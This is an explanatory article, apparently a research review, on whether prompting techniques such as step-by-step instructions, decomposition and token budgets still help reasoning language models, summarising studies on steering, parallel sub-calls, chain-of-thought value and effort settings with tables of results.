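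The 76% does not mean that a well-worded prompt could get a base model three-quarters of the way to a reasoning model, because no prompt can do what this method does. A prompt adds tokens to the model's input, whereas steering changes the network's activations in the middle of an answer. A second model that has already had the reasoning training determines when to steer and in which direction. In a test on two of the pairs, steering in a randomly chosen direction from the learned set cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

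The result suggests why prompts fall short. "Check your work" can get a model to perform a step it is capable of, but the instruction stays the same throughout the answer. In this experiment, the reasoning models determined when each step happened, and for those trained by reinforcement learning, steering was applied to only about 5% to 12% of the tokens.

The implications for commercial reasoning models are less clear. The training recipes for R1 and Inkling combine imitation with reinforcement learning, much like QwQ's, for which the recovery averaged about 20%.

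### Training models to hand out sub-problems

In all of these models, the questions and answers appear in one long trace. Some researchers have instead trained models to give parts of a problem to separate copies of themselves. This comes closest to decomposition prompting, because the model explicitly writes out how it divides the problem.

*Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) contrasts its method with self-ask, in which the developer designs the structure of the search. The paper's model can write a command that starts several "child" copies, each with its own instructions. The children work at the same time, and each receives only what the parent passes to it. Each returns a short result, and the parent continues without receiving the failed attempts. The model learned first from 500,000 demonstrations by a puzzle-solving program, then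 through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions.

This model solved 83.4% of Countdown puzzles with a 4,096-token context (the amount of text one copy can process at once), compared with 60.0% for a model that searched in a single trace. Reinforcement learning made the searches wider and deeper. But the model had just 228 million parameters and was trained only on this puzzle, and its small context put a single long trace at an unusual disadvantage.

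*ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to Qwen3-8B, a capable reasoning model. OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrote some of the model's own math traces so that independent parts became separate threads, each with a one-line outline. Only 959 of about 53,000 traces ended up in this first training set. The model then trained on 17,491 of its own correct parallel solutions, and finally with reinforcement learning.

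The reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and a bonus for parallel work. The bonus depended on the share of tokens outside the longest path, the part that determines how long the user waits:

share saved = 1 − (longest path ÷ all tokens)

bonus = half the share saved, up to 0.2

If a correct solution has 10,000 tokens and its longest path has 7,000, the share saved is 0.3 and the bonus is 0.15. A wrong answer earns no bonus, so the model gains nothing by splitting a problem carelessly.

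Across six sets of math problems, the parallel model scored 71.9% on average and the ordinary Qwen3-8B scored 72.2%. The parallel model ran 1.14 to 1.53 times as fast on the five sets where the researchers highlight a speedup. Splitting the work saved time but did not make the model more accurate, which suggests that the single trace was already getting the sub-problems right about as often.

There are theoretical reasons to expect sub-calls to help more on very long problems. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) studied a model that can call itself on a sub-problem, work in a fresh context and return only the answer. Each copy can make further calls. They proved that such a model can carry out a computation of T steps if each context holds the problem plus a number of tokens proportional to log T. For a billion steps, log₂ T is about 30, so the extra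 tokens would number a constant multiple of 30. A single chain that keeps all its work would need a context about as long as the computation.

Splitting the problem reduces only how much text the model processes at once. The total number of tokens can even grow, because different copies may solve the same sub-problem. The proof shows only that a suitable split exists. In their experiments on logic formulas and 4×4 Go, Yang and colleagues trained the models on traces that already contained the splits.

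The newest work tests whether a model can learn how to split up short problems and use the same method on long ones. In a recursive language model, a long text stays outside the model's context, and the model writes code that sends pieces of it to sub-calls. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a Qwen model in this setup on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. It scored about as well on the long tasks as on the short ones. When the same model had to process the text directly, it often did better on the short training tasks but much worse on the long ones.

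Zhang and colleagues then trained a 27-billion-parameter version on synthetic exercises that imitate single steps of the process. It scored 26.9% higher on average than the untrained version on eight hard benchmarks and used about half as many tokens. These benchmarks mostly require a model to search, label or rank large amounts of text, so the results provide little evidence about hard mathematics.

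A prompt can also set up this kind of recursion. One prompt in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) has a sub-call list the sub-questions and their dependencies, then sends out together all those that are ready to be answered. This resembles least-to-most prompting but is more elaborate. Without specific training, though, models can handle sub-calls badly. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction of the method, letting sub-calls make their own sub-calls reduced accuracy and caused long delays. DeepSeek v3.2 spent more than 12 minutes on one question about which of two labels was more common, and its output didn't follow the required format.

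### How much of this is decomposition made automatic?

Reasoning training teaches a model to decide for itself whether to ask a question. Self-ask prompts for that decision with a line in a template, which the model tends to fill in the same way every time, whereas R1 asks itself more questions when the problem is harder. This could be one reason the compositionality gap is smaller in reasoning models.

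Training also teaches models to abandon a bad way of splitting a question, which prompts like self-ask and least-to-most mostly don't. If a model starts the Taft question from the date of the Nobel Prize, a self-ask prompt will probably lead it to the wrong president, because the examples in the prompt contain no wrong steps. A reasoning model has learned to write "Wait" and reconsider, and the experiments with Llama suggest that this habit matters more than whether the training examples reach the right answer.

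The evidence is weakest that reasoning models divide problems into sub-questions without being told to. On Countdown, models set fewer sub-goals after reinforcement learning, and the large count of questions in reasoning traces didn't separate questions that divide a problem from those that test an idea. Explicit division became reliable when researchers supplied examples of splits or software built around sub-calls, and its clearest benefits were speed and the ability to handle long inputs. A prompt that specifies the parts could therefore still help a reasoning model when the user knows a good way to divide the task and the model might not find it.

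## Does a step-by-step prompt still help a model that already reasons?

In the tests published so far, a step-by-step prompt adds little to a large commercial reasoning model and makes it slower. Models without built-in reasoning still gain from the prompt, though less than in 2022, because most recent ones write out steps unprompted. One study found large gains for reasoning models, but it used small open models, and an unusually weak baseline probably explains much of the gain.

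### Eight models, 25 tries at each question

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (June 2025) tested the instruction "Think step by step." on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They ran five ordinary models and three reasoning models. Each model answered every question 25 times with the step-by-step instruction, 25 times with an instruction to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking", and 25 times with only the question.

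The table compares the step-by-step prompt with the instruction to answer directly, in percentage points.

| Model | Kind | Change in average accuracy | Change in questions right all 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ordinary | +13.5 | Fell |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | No significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Ordinary | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
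| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | +4.4, which could be chance | Fell |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | +3.1 | No significant change |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | +2.9 | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | −3.3 | −13.1 |

The reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer with the step-by-step prompt, which added about 10 to 20 seconds per request. The ordinary models took 35% to 600% longer, but this added only 5 to 15 seconds because they were much faster to begin with.

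A three-point gain isn't worth that much waiting, and it may overstate the phrase's effect. The comparison prompt told the models not to think, which could have shortened their reasoning. The gain might be even smaller compared with a plain question. Meincke and colleagues found that many of the ordinary models already wrote out some steps when given only the question, and that asking those models for steps made little difference.

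### Better on average, less consistent

With the step-by-step prompt, three of the five ordinary models gave more correct answers on average, but there were fewer questions that they got right on every attempt. A made-up example shows how both can happen.

Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. When the model answers directly, it gets an easy question right 99.9% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time. When it writes out steps, its accuracy on hard questions rises to 50%, but on easy ones it slips to 98%. The chance of getting a question right in all 25 tries is the accuracy multiplied by itself 25 times. For an easy question that is 0.999²⁵, or about 98%, with direct answers and 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, with steps. These are the expected scores:

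| Score | Direct answers | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 74% |
| Questions right at least 13 times in 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Questions right at least 23 times in 25 | 50 | 49 |
| Questions right all 25 times | 49 | 30 |

Accuracy on the easy questions drops, probably because a written solution involves many more random token choices than a single-letter answer, and any of them can go wrong.

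Meincke and colleagues used the same cut-offs of 51%, 90% and 100%, and the choice of cut-off also affects their conclusions about reasoning models. The phrase raised o4-mini's score by 5.6 points at the 51% cut-off, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.1 points at the 90% cut-off and 13.1 at 100%. Average accuracy is the right measure for someone who asks a question once, but someone who runs the same kind of request thousands of times without checking the results may care more about the bottom row, where the phrase often did harm.

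### Worked examples for small reasoning models

Three months earlier, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, had come to nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested seven open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, five of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on six sets of math problems. Each model received the plain question, the question with "Let's think step by step.", or the question after five worked examples. The two chain-of-thought prompts raised accuracy in 72% of cases. Here are the results, in percent, for three of the models:

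| Model distilled from R1 | Test | Plain question | Step-by-step phrase | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 5.7 | 32.8 | 31.3 |
| | MATH (competition problems) | 14.4 | 37.7 | 55.4 |
| | AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 8B | GSM8K | 78.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| | MATH | 64.3 | 68.4 | 66.7 |
| | AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 3.3 | 23.3 |
| 32B | GSM8K | 82.7 | 92.0 | 83.2 |
| | MATH | 42.3 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
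| | AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 43.3 |

A single worked example did best on the AIME, raising the 32-billion model's score from 3 of the 30 problems to 17, compared with 13 for five examples. The prompts also reduced what Ge and colleagues call reflections, phrases such as "Wait" that reopen a step. The 32-billion model wrote an average of 414 of these per AIME problem when given the plain question and 2.6 when given five examples. The researchers think training made the models overreact to such words, since the distilled 8-billion model gave them much more attention than the Llama model it was built from.

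Four hundred reflections on one problem suggest a model stuck in a loop, and the plain-question scores look too low. DeepSeek reported 72.6% for the same 32-billion model on the same exam, higher than Ge and colleagues got with any prompt. The likely reason is their setup, which gave the models raw text ("Question:" followed by the problem and "Answer:") and always picked the most likely next token. A reasoning model learns to begin its trace in a particular chat format and may not begin one without it. Always taking the most likely token can also trap a model in repetition. Both problems seem to appear in the results, since many traces under the plain prompt had fewer than 30 tokens while others ran on and on. In that state, almost any text that gives the model a pattern to follow could help a lot.

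The 8-billion-parameter model fits this explanation. Because it is built on Llama, its prompts used the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", which look more like a conversation. It solved 11 AIME problems when given the plain question, by far the most of the five distilled models, but only 1 when the step-by-step phrase was added. This is only one model, and its different base could also explain the result.

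Unlike Ge and colleagues, Meincke and colleagues tested large commercial models through their makers' services, used multiple-choice science questions, and did not try worked examples. Ge and colleagues found that the larger of their models gained little on easy math and much more on hard math, so a science test might miss the kind of problem where prompts help. But DeepSeek had reported that worked examples consistently lowered R1's scores, which makes it doubtful that the gains carry over to large models. One worked example beat five by four problems on one exam, which may be chance. Neither study explains why Gemini 2.5 Flash became less consistent.

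### Newer tests, and what counts as a direct answer

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separated the phrase from the worked examples more cleanly in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. Their three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. None is a reasoning model in the sense used here, but Mathstral was tuned for multi-step mathematics and Qwen2.5 was strong at it. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with the best result for each kind of example.

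| Model | Plain question | Step-by-step phrase | Examples written by people | The model's own solutions as examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |

Llama gained 14 points from the phrase, and the other two gained about 2. One published answer from Llama shows the kind of error the phrase fixes. Asked how much water is in a mixed drink, Llama wrote "16 liters" first, then worked out the correct answer, 15, and finally went back to 16. Mathstral wrote its steps first without being told to, so the phrase made little difference.

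Human-written examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that copying someone else's style and format distracts a model that already has a good style of its own. The scoring method can exaggerate the drop. With one example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when software searched its output for the answer in the dataset's format, and 86.9% when a second prompt asked the model to state its final number.

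These results concern models from 2024. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in November 2026, with 29 open models, six larger ones and Alibaba's commercial Qwen4-Max. They turned off the reasoning mode in any model that had one. They focused on the direct answers that step-by-step answers are compared with, and obtained them in two ways. In the requested version, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working. In the forced version, the software wrote the opening of the answer and stopped the model after 16 more tokens.

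Models often ignored the request. On math problems, 43% of the answers the 29 open models gave after the request ran past 16 tokens, and about two-thirds of those long answers contained actual reasoning. Even when the models were told more bluntly not to show any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long.

This changes the apparent value of the step-by-step prompt a great deal. On 398 competition problems, Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points from the prompt when the researchers compared it with requested answers, and 16.0 points when they compared it with forced ones. The difference is about what one would expect. If a model already reasons in 79% of its supposedly direct answers, as Qwen4-Max seemed to, the prompt can help only with the other 21%:

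(1 − 0.79) × 16.0 = 3.4 points

Writing out steps still helps this model a lot, but it usually writes them without being asked, so asking for them adds little.

Ariel and colleagues apply this to the claim by Meincke and colleagues that step-by-step prompts mostly help older and smaller models. That claim rests on comparisons with requested answers, which hide the prompts' benefit most in models that reason unprompted. With forced answers, stronger models gained more than weaker ones on all three main tests. The requested comparison is still the relevant one for a user choosing a prompt, since few people cut a model off after 16 tokens.

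The experiment ran with the reasoning modes off, so it did not test adding the phrase on top of a reasoning trace. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test that repeats Meincke and colleagues' design on the GPT-6 or Claude 5 models.

### What the developers advise

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for early reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, says that "think step by step" is unnecessary because these models reason internally, and that it can sometimes hurt performance. It recommends short, direct prompts that state the goal and any constraints precisely. It also recommends trying a prompt without examples first, and making sure that any examples added later closely match the instructions. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also warned against "boomer prompts", a label that confused people because it could mean either overly detailed prompts or old techniques.

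A step-by-step prompt is still useful when the model's reasoning is turned off. OpenAI's later guide, *Using GPT-5.4*, suggests telling the model to "Think carefully and outline your steps before answering" at the effort setting "none", which is GPT-5.4's default. Its example question is how much gold it would take to coat the Statue of Liberty in a layer 1 mm thick. With no reasoning trace, the model has to do its intermediate work in the visible answer, as an ordinary model does. Anthropic's 2025 advice made the same distinction. It recommended traditional chain-of-thought prompting, with tags around the reasoning, when reasoning was off, and starting with general instructions when it was on.

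OpenAI's guide also treats effort as a "last-mile" adjustment. Before raising it, the guide recommends trying rules for when the task is complete and a final check of the result against the requirements. If the model still stops too early, the guide suggests telling it to look for edge cases and not settle for the first plausible answer. These instructions give the model information it lacks, such as what a finished job looks like, whereas "think step by step" asks a reasoning model for something it already does. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises describing the desired outcome and leaving out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters.

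The case where the old phrase helps is becoming rarer, because developers can't turn reasoning off in most of the newest flagship models.

| Company | Reasoning always on | Developers can turn reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5; Claude Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5; Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5, at high effort or below |
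| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | |

The entries for Moonshot and Z.ai come from Tinfoil, which hosts their models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 falls in between because developers can switch off its reasoning before the answer, but it still writes short progress updates between tool calls.

Step-by-step prompts can even backfire on some Claude models. Anthropic warns that Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and several others may refuse requests to include their internal reasoning in the visible answer. Asking for a worked solution is presumably fine, but demanding the model's full thoughts might lead to a refusal.

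### The same model with and without reasoning

If a good prompt could make an ordinary model as accurate as a reasoning model, reasoning training would be unnecessary. Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a fairer test of this than comparing GPT-4o with o1, which may differ in many other ways, because each Qwen3 model can answer with or without reasoning. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), Alibaba fine-tuned the largest Qwen3 models on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, and the smaller models learned both modes from the largest ones. To turn reasoning off, the software starts the reply with an empty reasoning block, and the model has learned to answer straight after it.

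*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B solved 63% of AIME 2024 with reasoning on and 24% with it off. Its average output was 11,394 tokens with reasoning and 4,062 without. AIME answers have at most three digits, so the model was clearly writing out steps even with reasoning off. A successful step-by-step prompt would produce roughly the same behavior, yet the model scored 39 points lower than it did with reasoning on. This suggests that, on competition math, getting a model to write steps provides less than half the benefit of reasoning training.

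One apparent exception, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, is effectively a reasoning model. Alibaba released it as a non-reasoning model with no reasoning switch, but derived it from a model that had both modes, and it apparently still reasons. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that it solved 63.3% of AIME 2024 from a bare prompt, as well as the larger model did with reasoning on, and wrote about 9,900 tokens per problem. Adding Qwen's command for turning reasoning off shortened its answers only slightly, and it solved two fewer of the 30 problems.

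A prompt can improve results only a little when a model already does well without reasoning. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on 2,417 multi-step reasoning examples. The model scored 96.1% on exact match without reasoning and 97.6% with it, and the main experiments left reasoning off because of the cost. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) found that when Qwen3 models assigned diagnosis codes to German tumor records, reasoning did not raise their accuracy, often lowered it, and made them more than 100 times slower.

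Ariel and colleagues list a 2026 comparison of prompting and built-in reasoning on newer models, in which Preet and colleagues found that prompting techniques brought only small gains, while switching reasoning on raised accuracy by 2.1 to 12.7 points, depending on the model. A good prompt could plausibly do as well as built-in reasoning for the models at the bottom of that range, but this seems unlikely for those at the top.

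## Can the wording of a prompt change how long a reasoning model thinks?

The wording of a prompt can change how long a reasoning model thinks, but only roughly. In recent tests, asking a model to be concise shortened its reasoning, and asking it to "think hard" lengthened it. Stating a number of tokens worked no better than mentioning a limited budget, at least for a model not trained to follow such numbers. Instructions about the form of the reasoning mostly failed.

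### Asking ordinary models to be brief

Researchers first asked ordinary models to be brief to make chain-of-thought prompting cheaper. In *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, Renze and Guven (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. They added "Be concise" to a step-by-step prompt and shortened its one worked example. The answers became about half as long, and average accuracy hardly changed, although GPT-3.5's accuracy on math fell by about 28%. The total cost fell by only 23%, because the developer still had to pay for the prompt.

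Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, asked models to limit each step to five words. One of their problems says that Jason had 20 lollipops, gave some to Denny and now has 12. A normal chain of thought takes several numbered sentences to reach the answer. The draft version is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8". These are the results on GSM8K, with the average number of output tokens in brackets:

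| Model | Worked examples in the prompt? | Direct answer | Full steps | Five-word steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 53.3% | 95.4% (205) | 91.1% (44) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 64.6% | 95.8% (190) | 91.4% (40) |
| GPT-4o | No | 56.9% | 94.8% (278) | 84.4% (76) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 61.9% | 90.4% (249) | 65.5% (74) |

With examples, the drafts used about 80% fewer tokens, but the models made roughly twice as many mistakes. Without examples, Claude did little better than when it answered directly. Xu and colleagues suspect that models have seen little text in this clipped style during training. Four small models, of up to about 3 billion parameters, lost between 8 and 27 points of accuracy even with examples.

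Short drafts were enough on simpler tasks. When the models had to track whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it, both solved every problem with either short drafts or longer steps, and the drafts used 68% to 86% fewer tokens. This fits the explanation that written steps help by carrying intermediate results forward, since a draft that records which side is up contains everything the next step needs.

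### Stating a token budget

A developer can also put a token budget in the prompt. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) added phrases such as "use less than 50 tokens" to "Let's think step by step". Their main example asks how many hours someone's after-work activities take. GPT-4o-mini used 258 tokens with no budget and 86 with a budget of 50. With a budget of 10 it used 157, so lowering the budget from 50 to 10 made the answer longer.

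Han and colleagues saw the same rebound on college-level math problems with GPT-4o-mini and Yi-lightning. They think the model stops following a limit it cannot meet and returns to its usual style. To avoid this, they first asked the model to estimate how many tokens a question needed, then put that estimate in the prompt. Across six sets of math problems, GPT-4o-mini's average output fell from 461 tokens to 149, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.0%. On the college-level problems, its accuracy fell by 8 percentage points.

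They also tried the method on one reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, with the college-level problems. It averaged 1,164 output tokens with the step-by-step prompt and 678 with the estimated budget, while accuracy went from 97.3% to 96.7%. Telling o3-mini to answer directly did about as well, with 602 tokens and 96.0% accuracy, so the estimated budget may have added little. The problems were also too easy for o3-mini to show much about how shorter reasoning affects accuracy.

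### Why compare runs at the same length?

Suppose a reasoning model normally writes 1,000 tokens and gets 75% of questions right, and with "be concise" it writes 600 tokens and gets 74%. These figures alone don't show whether the instruction made the reasoning more efficient. If the normal runs would also get 74% right when cut off at 600 tokens, the instruction only made the model stop sooner. If they would get only 65% right, the instruction improved the reasoning itself.

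*Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) therefore compared runs at the same number of tokens. The researchers cut each trace at a fixed point, closed the reasoning block and checked which answer option the model then gave the highest probability. If the model had already finished, they used the answer it had given. They used two multiple-choice tests, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects and offers up to ten options per question.

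The researchers first checked that this procedure measured a real effect. Qwen3-14B, an open model run in reasoning mode, scored 50.4% on MMLU-Pro before any reasoning, 60.0% when its reasoning was cut off at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048, 76.6% at 8,192, and 76.8% when allowed to finish. When the researchers replaced its partial trace with one from a different question, accuracy dropped by about 18 points, so the score depends on the trace's content as well as its length.

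### A limit that the model barely tracks

Carlon and colleagues then told Qwen3-14B that it had "at most" a certain number of reasoning tokens, from 512 to 16,384, and should choose a strategy to suit. They did not cut off the traces. The table shows the median trace length and how many traces stayed within the limit.

| Stated limit | GPQA Diamond, median tokens | Within the limit | MMLU-Pro, median tokens | Within the limit |
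|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,487 | | 1,094 | |
| 512 | 3,741 | 1.9% | 885 | 23.6% |
| 2,048 | 3,647 | 29.6% | 881 | 77.5% |
| 8,192 | 3,699 | 90.6% | 929 | 96.4% |
| 16,384 | 3,925 | 99.2% | 905 | 99.6% |

Stating any limit shortened the traces by 12% to 17% (geometric mean), but the size of the limit made almost no difference. The fitted trend implies that raising it 32-fold lengthened a trace by about 4% on GPQA Diamond and 6% on MMLU-Pro. The high compliance at the larger limits is weak evidence that those limits had an effect, since most traces would have fitted anyway.

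The model's activations do encode the limit at first. Using the activations at the end of the prompt, a simple classifier could identify which of the four limits the prompt contained with more than 90% accuracy. After 64 tokens of reasoning, it did no better than chance, though it could still tell somewhat better than chance whether the prompt had mentioned a limit. The model seems to retain a weak signal that it was given a limit but lose the specific number.

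The stated limit also did not reliably improve the answer available at a given point. On GPQA Diamond, the difference from an ordinary run cut at the same length ranged from −0.5 to +1.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, the difference was +2.0 points at 512 tokens, the only result clearly above zero, and between −0.9 and +0.7 at the later cut-offs.

Training can teach a model to follow a token budget stated in its prompt. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) cites L1, which trains a model on prompts that state a token count, as evidence that models can keep to a given budget. Qwen3's developers enforce its budget with software that interrupts the reasoning, so it needed less training to follow a number in the prompt.

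### "Concise" worked better than a number

To find out which part of the wording matters, Carlon and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B on the 500 MMLU-Pro questions with no extra instruction and with eight different instructions, eight times per question.

| Instruction | Median tokens | Finished by 512 tokens | Accuracy when cut at 512 | Accuracy when cut at 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,083 | 20.3% | 59.7% | 72.1% |
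| Limit of 512, with advice on strategy | 900 | 25.0% | 60.1% | 72.0% |
| Limit of 2,048, with advice on strategy | 921 | 23.5% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Reasoning will stop after exactly 512 | 857 | 25.4% | 61.3% | 72.6% |
| Reasoning will stop after exactly 2,048 | 900 | 23.0% | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Limited budget, no number, with advice on strategy | 874 | 25.0% | 60.1% | 71.8% |
| Limit of 512 and nothing else | 924 | 24.1% | 60.9% | 72.6% |
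| An irrelevant "control number" of 512 | 1,020 | 21.2% | 60.0% | 72.0% |
| Be very concise and reach a usable answer quickly | 679 | 36.4% | 63.5% | 73.1% |

A prompt that called the budget "limited" without giving a number shortened the traces as much as one that stated a limit of 512 tokens. Stating the true cut-off gave no advantage over stating the wrong one. Asking for a concise, early answer shortened the traces most and gained 3.8 points when the researchers cut the runs at 512 tokens. Its gain of 1.0 point at 2,048 tokens could be chance.

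The 3.8 points came partly from finishing sooner and partly from better unfinished reasoning. Carlon and colleagues paired each concise run with an ordinary run on the same question:

- In 62% of pairs, neither run had finished by 512 tokens. The concise runs were 4.0 points more accurate here, which contributed 2.5 points to the overall gain.
- In 18% of pairs, only the concise run had finished. It was 8.6 points more accurate, which contributed 1.5 points.
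- The remaining pairs slightly favored the ordinary runs and took back about 0.2 points.

Some of the advantage among unfinished runs could come from the instruction itself, which is still in the prompt when the software forces an answer. To test this, the researchers placed the concise traces under the ordinary prompt before reading the answer. The advantage shrank from 4.0 to 2.7 points but did not disappear, so the traces themselves were better at that stage. Perhaps the model spent fewer of its first 512 tokens restating the question or exploring side issues, but the experiment did not test this.

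Concise reasoning seems to lower accuracy when the token limit is high. In a separate set of runs, the same instruction to be concise lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 2.1 points at a cut-off of 8,192 tokens and by 2.7 at 16,384. These runs are weaker evidence because the researchers did not have their random seeds or exact tokens. In the same set, the opposite request, for thorough reasoning that explores alternatives and checks the answer, raised the median length from 1,184 tokens to 1,299, about 10%. With a 512-token cut-off, accuracy was about the same with or without this request, but that cut-off is too early to show whether thorough reasoning helps.

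### Low effort mostly finishes sooner

OpenAI's gpt-oss models also receive their effort setting as text, such as "Reasoning: low" in the system message. Carlon and colleagues let gpt-oss finish at low or medium effort, then ran the same question at high effort and cut that run off at the length of the first.

| Model | Test | Low effort, finished | High effort, cut at that length | Medium effort, finished | High effort, cut at that length |
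|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA Diamond | 55.9% | 41.4% | 64.9% | 47.5% |
| | MMLU-Pro | 64.2% | 43.3% | 72.4% | 54.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA Diamond | 65.0% | 41.4% | 68.5% | 44.9% |
| | MMLU-Pro | 75.5% | 49.2% | 79.1% | 54.9% |

The lower setting led by 14.5 to 26.3 points. This comparison favors the lower setting, because that setting determines when both runs have to answer. The researchers therefore also cut every run at 512 tokens. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b scored 19 points higher at low effort than at high effort, and 15.8 of those points came from questions that the low-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. Across all models and tests, when neither run had finished, the differences were small and went in both directions.

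High effort could still be more accurate when the researchers let the model finish. A developer with a hard deadline may therefore do better with low effort, while one who can wait may do better with high. The model's probabilities are a poor guide to which early answers to trust. When a finished low- or medium-effort run was wrong, the model had usually put almost all the probability on its chosen option, and in most such cases the correct option got less than 0.01%.

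Adding a stated limit on top of the effort setting didn't help much either. Of twelve combinations of model, test and effort, ten showed no clear difference at 512 tokens, one lost 5.6 points, and one had a borderline gain of 2.7 points.

The study covers two families of open models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. Carlon and colleagues warn that it doesn't compare prompts with effort settings directly, since they tested prompts on Qwen and effort settings on gpt-oss. On open-ended math, which they tested with only one run per question, a stated limit gave Qwen no clear gain, and low and medium effort on gpt-oss led by 34 to 42 points when they finished.

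### What Anthropic says about its own models

Anthropic's guide to steering Claude offers wording for the system prompt, which affects the whole conversation, as well as phrases for single messages. One suggestion for the system prompt is "This task involves multistep reasoning. Think carefully before responding." Another tells Claude that thinking adds latency and that it should respond directly when in doubt.

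The phrases for single messages suit a program that runs Claude as an agent. The program could ask for hard thinking on planning steps and direct answers on routine confirmations. Using these phrases instead of changing the main effort setting can also save money. Providers store the processed form of a long prompt so that the next request can reuse it at a lower price. Changing the main effort setting mid-conversation can make that stored copy unusable, whereas a phrase in the latest message leaves it intact. In Anthropic's demonstration, switching Claude Opus 5.5 from medium to low effort forced the system to process 3,546 tokens again.

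If one of these phrases doesn't work, Anthropic suggests a more direct wording. On Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, "Answer directly without deliberating." does not reliably reduce thinking, and in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. For these models, Anthropic recommends changing the effort level for the individual message, a test feature that also preserves the stored prompt. But even at the highest effort levels, Claude can skip thinking on a request that only processes the result of a tool call.

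Anthropic gives no figures for how much either phrase changes reasoning length or answer accuracy. A phrase that works on one Claude model may have no effect on the next.

### "Think hard" at low effort

In a small test by the software vendor Raindrop, adding a phrase to the prompt at low effort lengthened reasoning about as much as switching to high effort. *Think harder* used three easy math problems, such as counting the distinct arrangements of the letters in MISSISSIPPI, and added "Think hard about this problem. Be thorough and check your work carefully." On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this raised the average number of reasoning tokens at low effort from 60 to 114, compared with 113 at high effort without the phrase. At maximum effort, the phrase raised the average from 144 to 210.

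The result for Claude Opus 5 is less clear. At low effort, the phrase raised total output from 424 tokens to 704, more than the 662 used at high effort without it. But reasoning tokens rose only from 42 to 54, so nearly all of the extra text was in the visible answer. A developer who tracked only reasoning tokens would miss most of the increase.

Raindrop's report gives token counts but no accuracy, so it doesn't show that the extra tokens were useful. Its three easy problems also favor the phrase, because GPT-5.6 Sol's low and maximum settings differ by only 84 reasoning tokens on them. On hard competition problems, moving up the effort scale added tens of thousands of tokens to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's output, and two sentences of encouragement would probably not add that many.

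The phrase had more effect in the user's message than in the system prompt. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, it led to 1,383 tokens in the user's message and 1,120 in the system prompt. A company that sets low effort to control costs can't be sure this will work, because its users can type "think hard" themselves.

### Telling the model how to reason

Length is only one thing that a user might want to control. A user might also want the trace to take a particular form, such as a list of sub-questions with answers. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, tested how well reasoning models follow instructions of this general kind. They took 300 questions, from school arithmetic to graduate science, and attached one of six instructions to each, all of which software could check:

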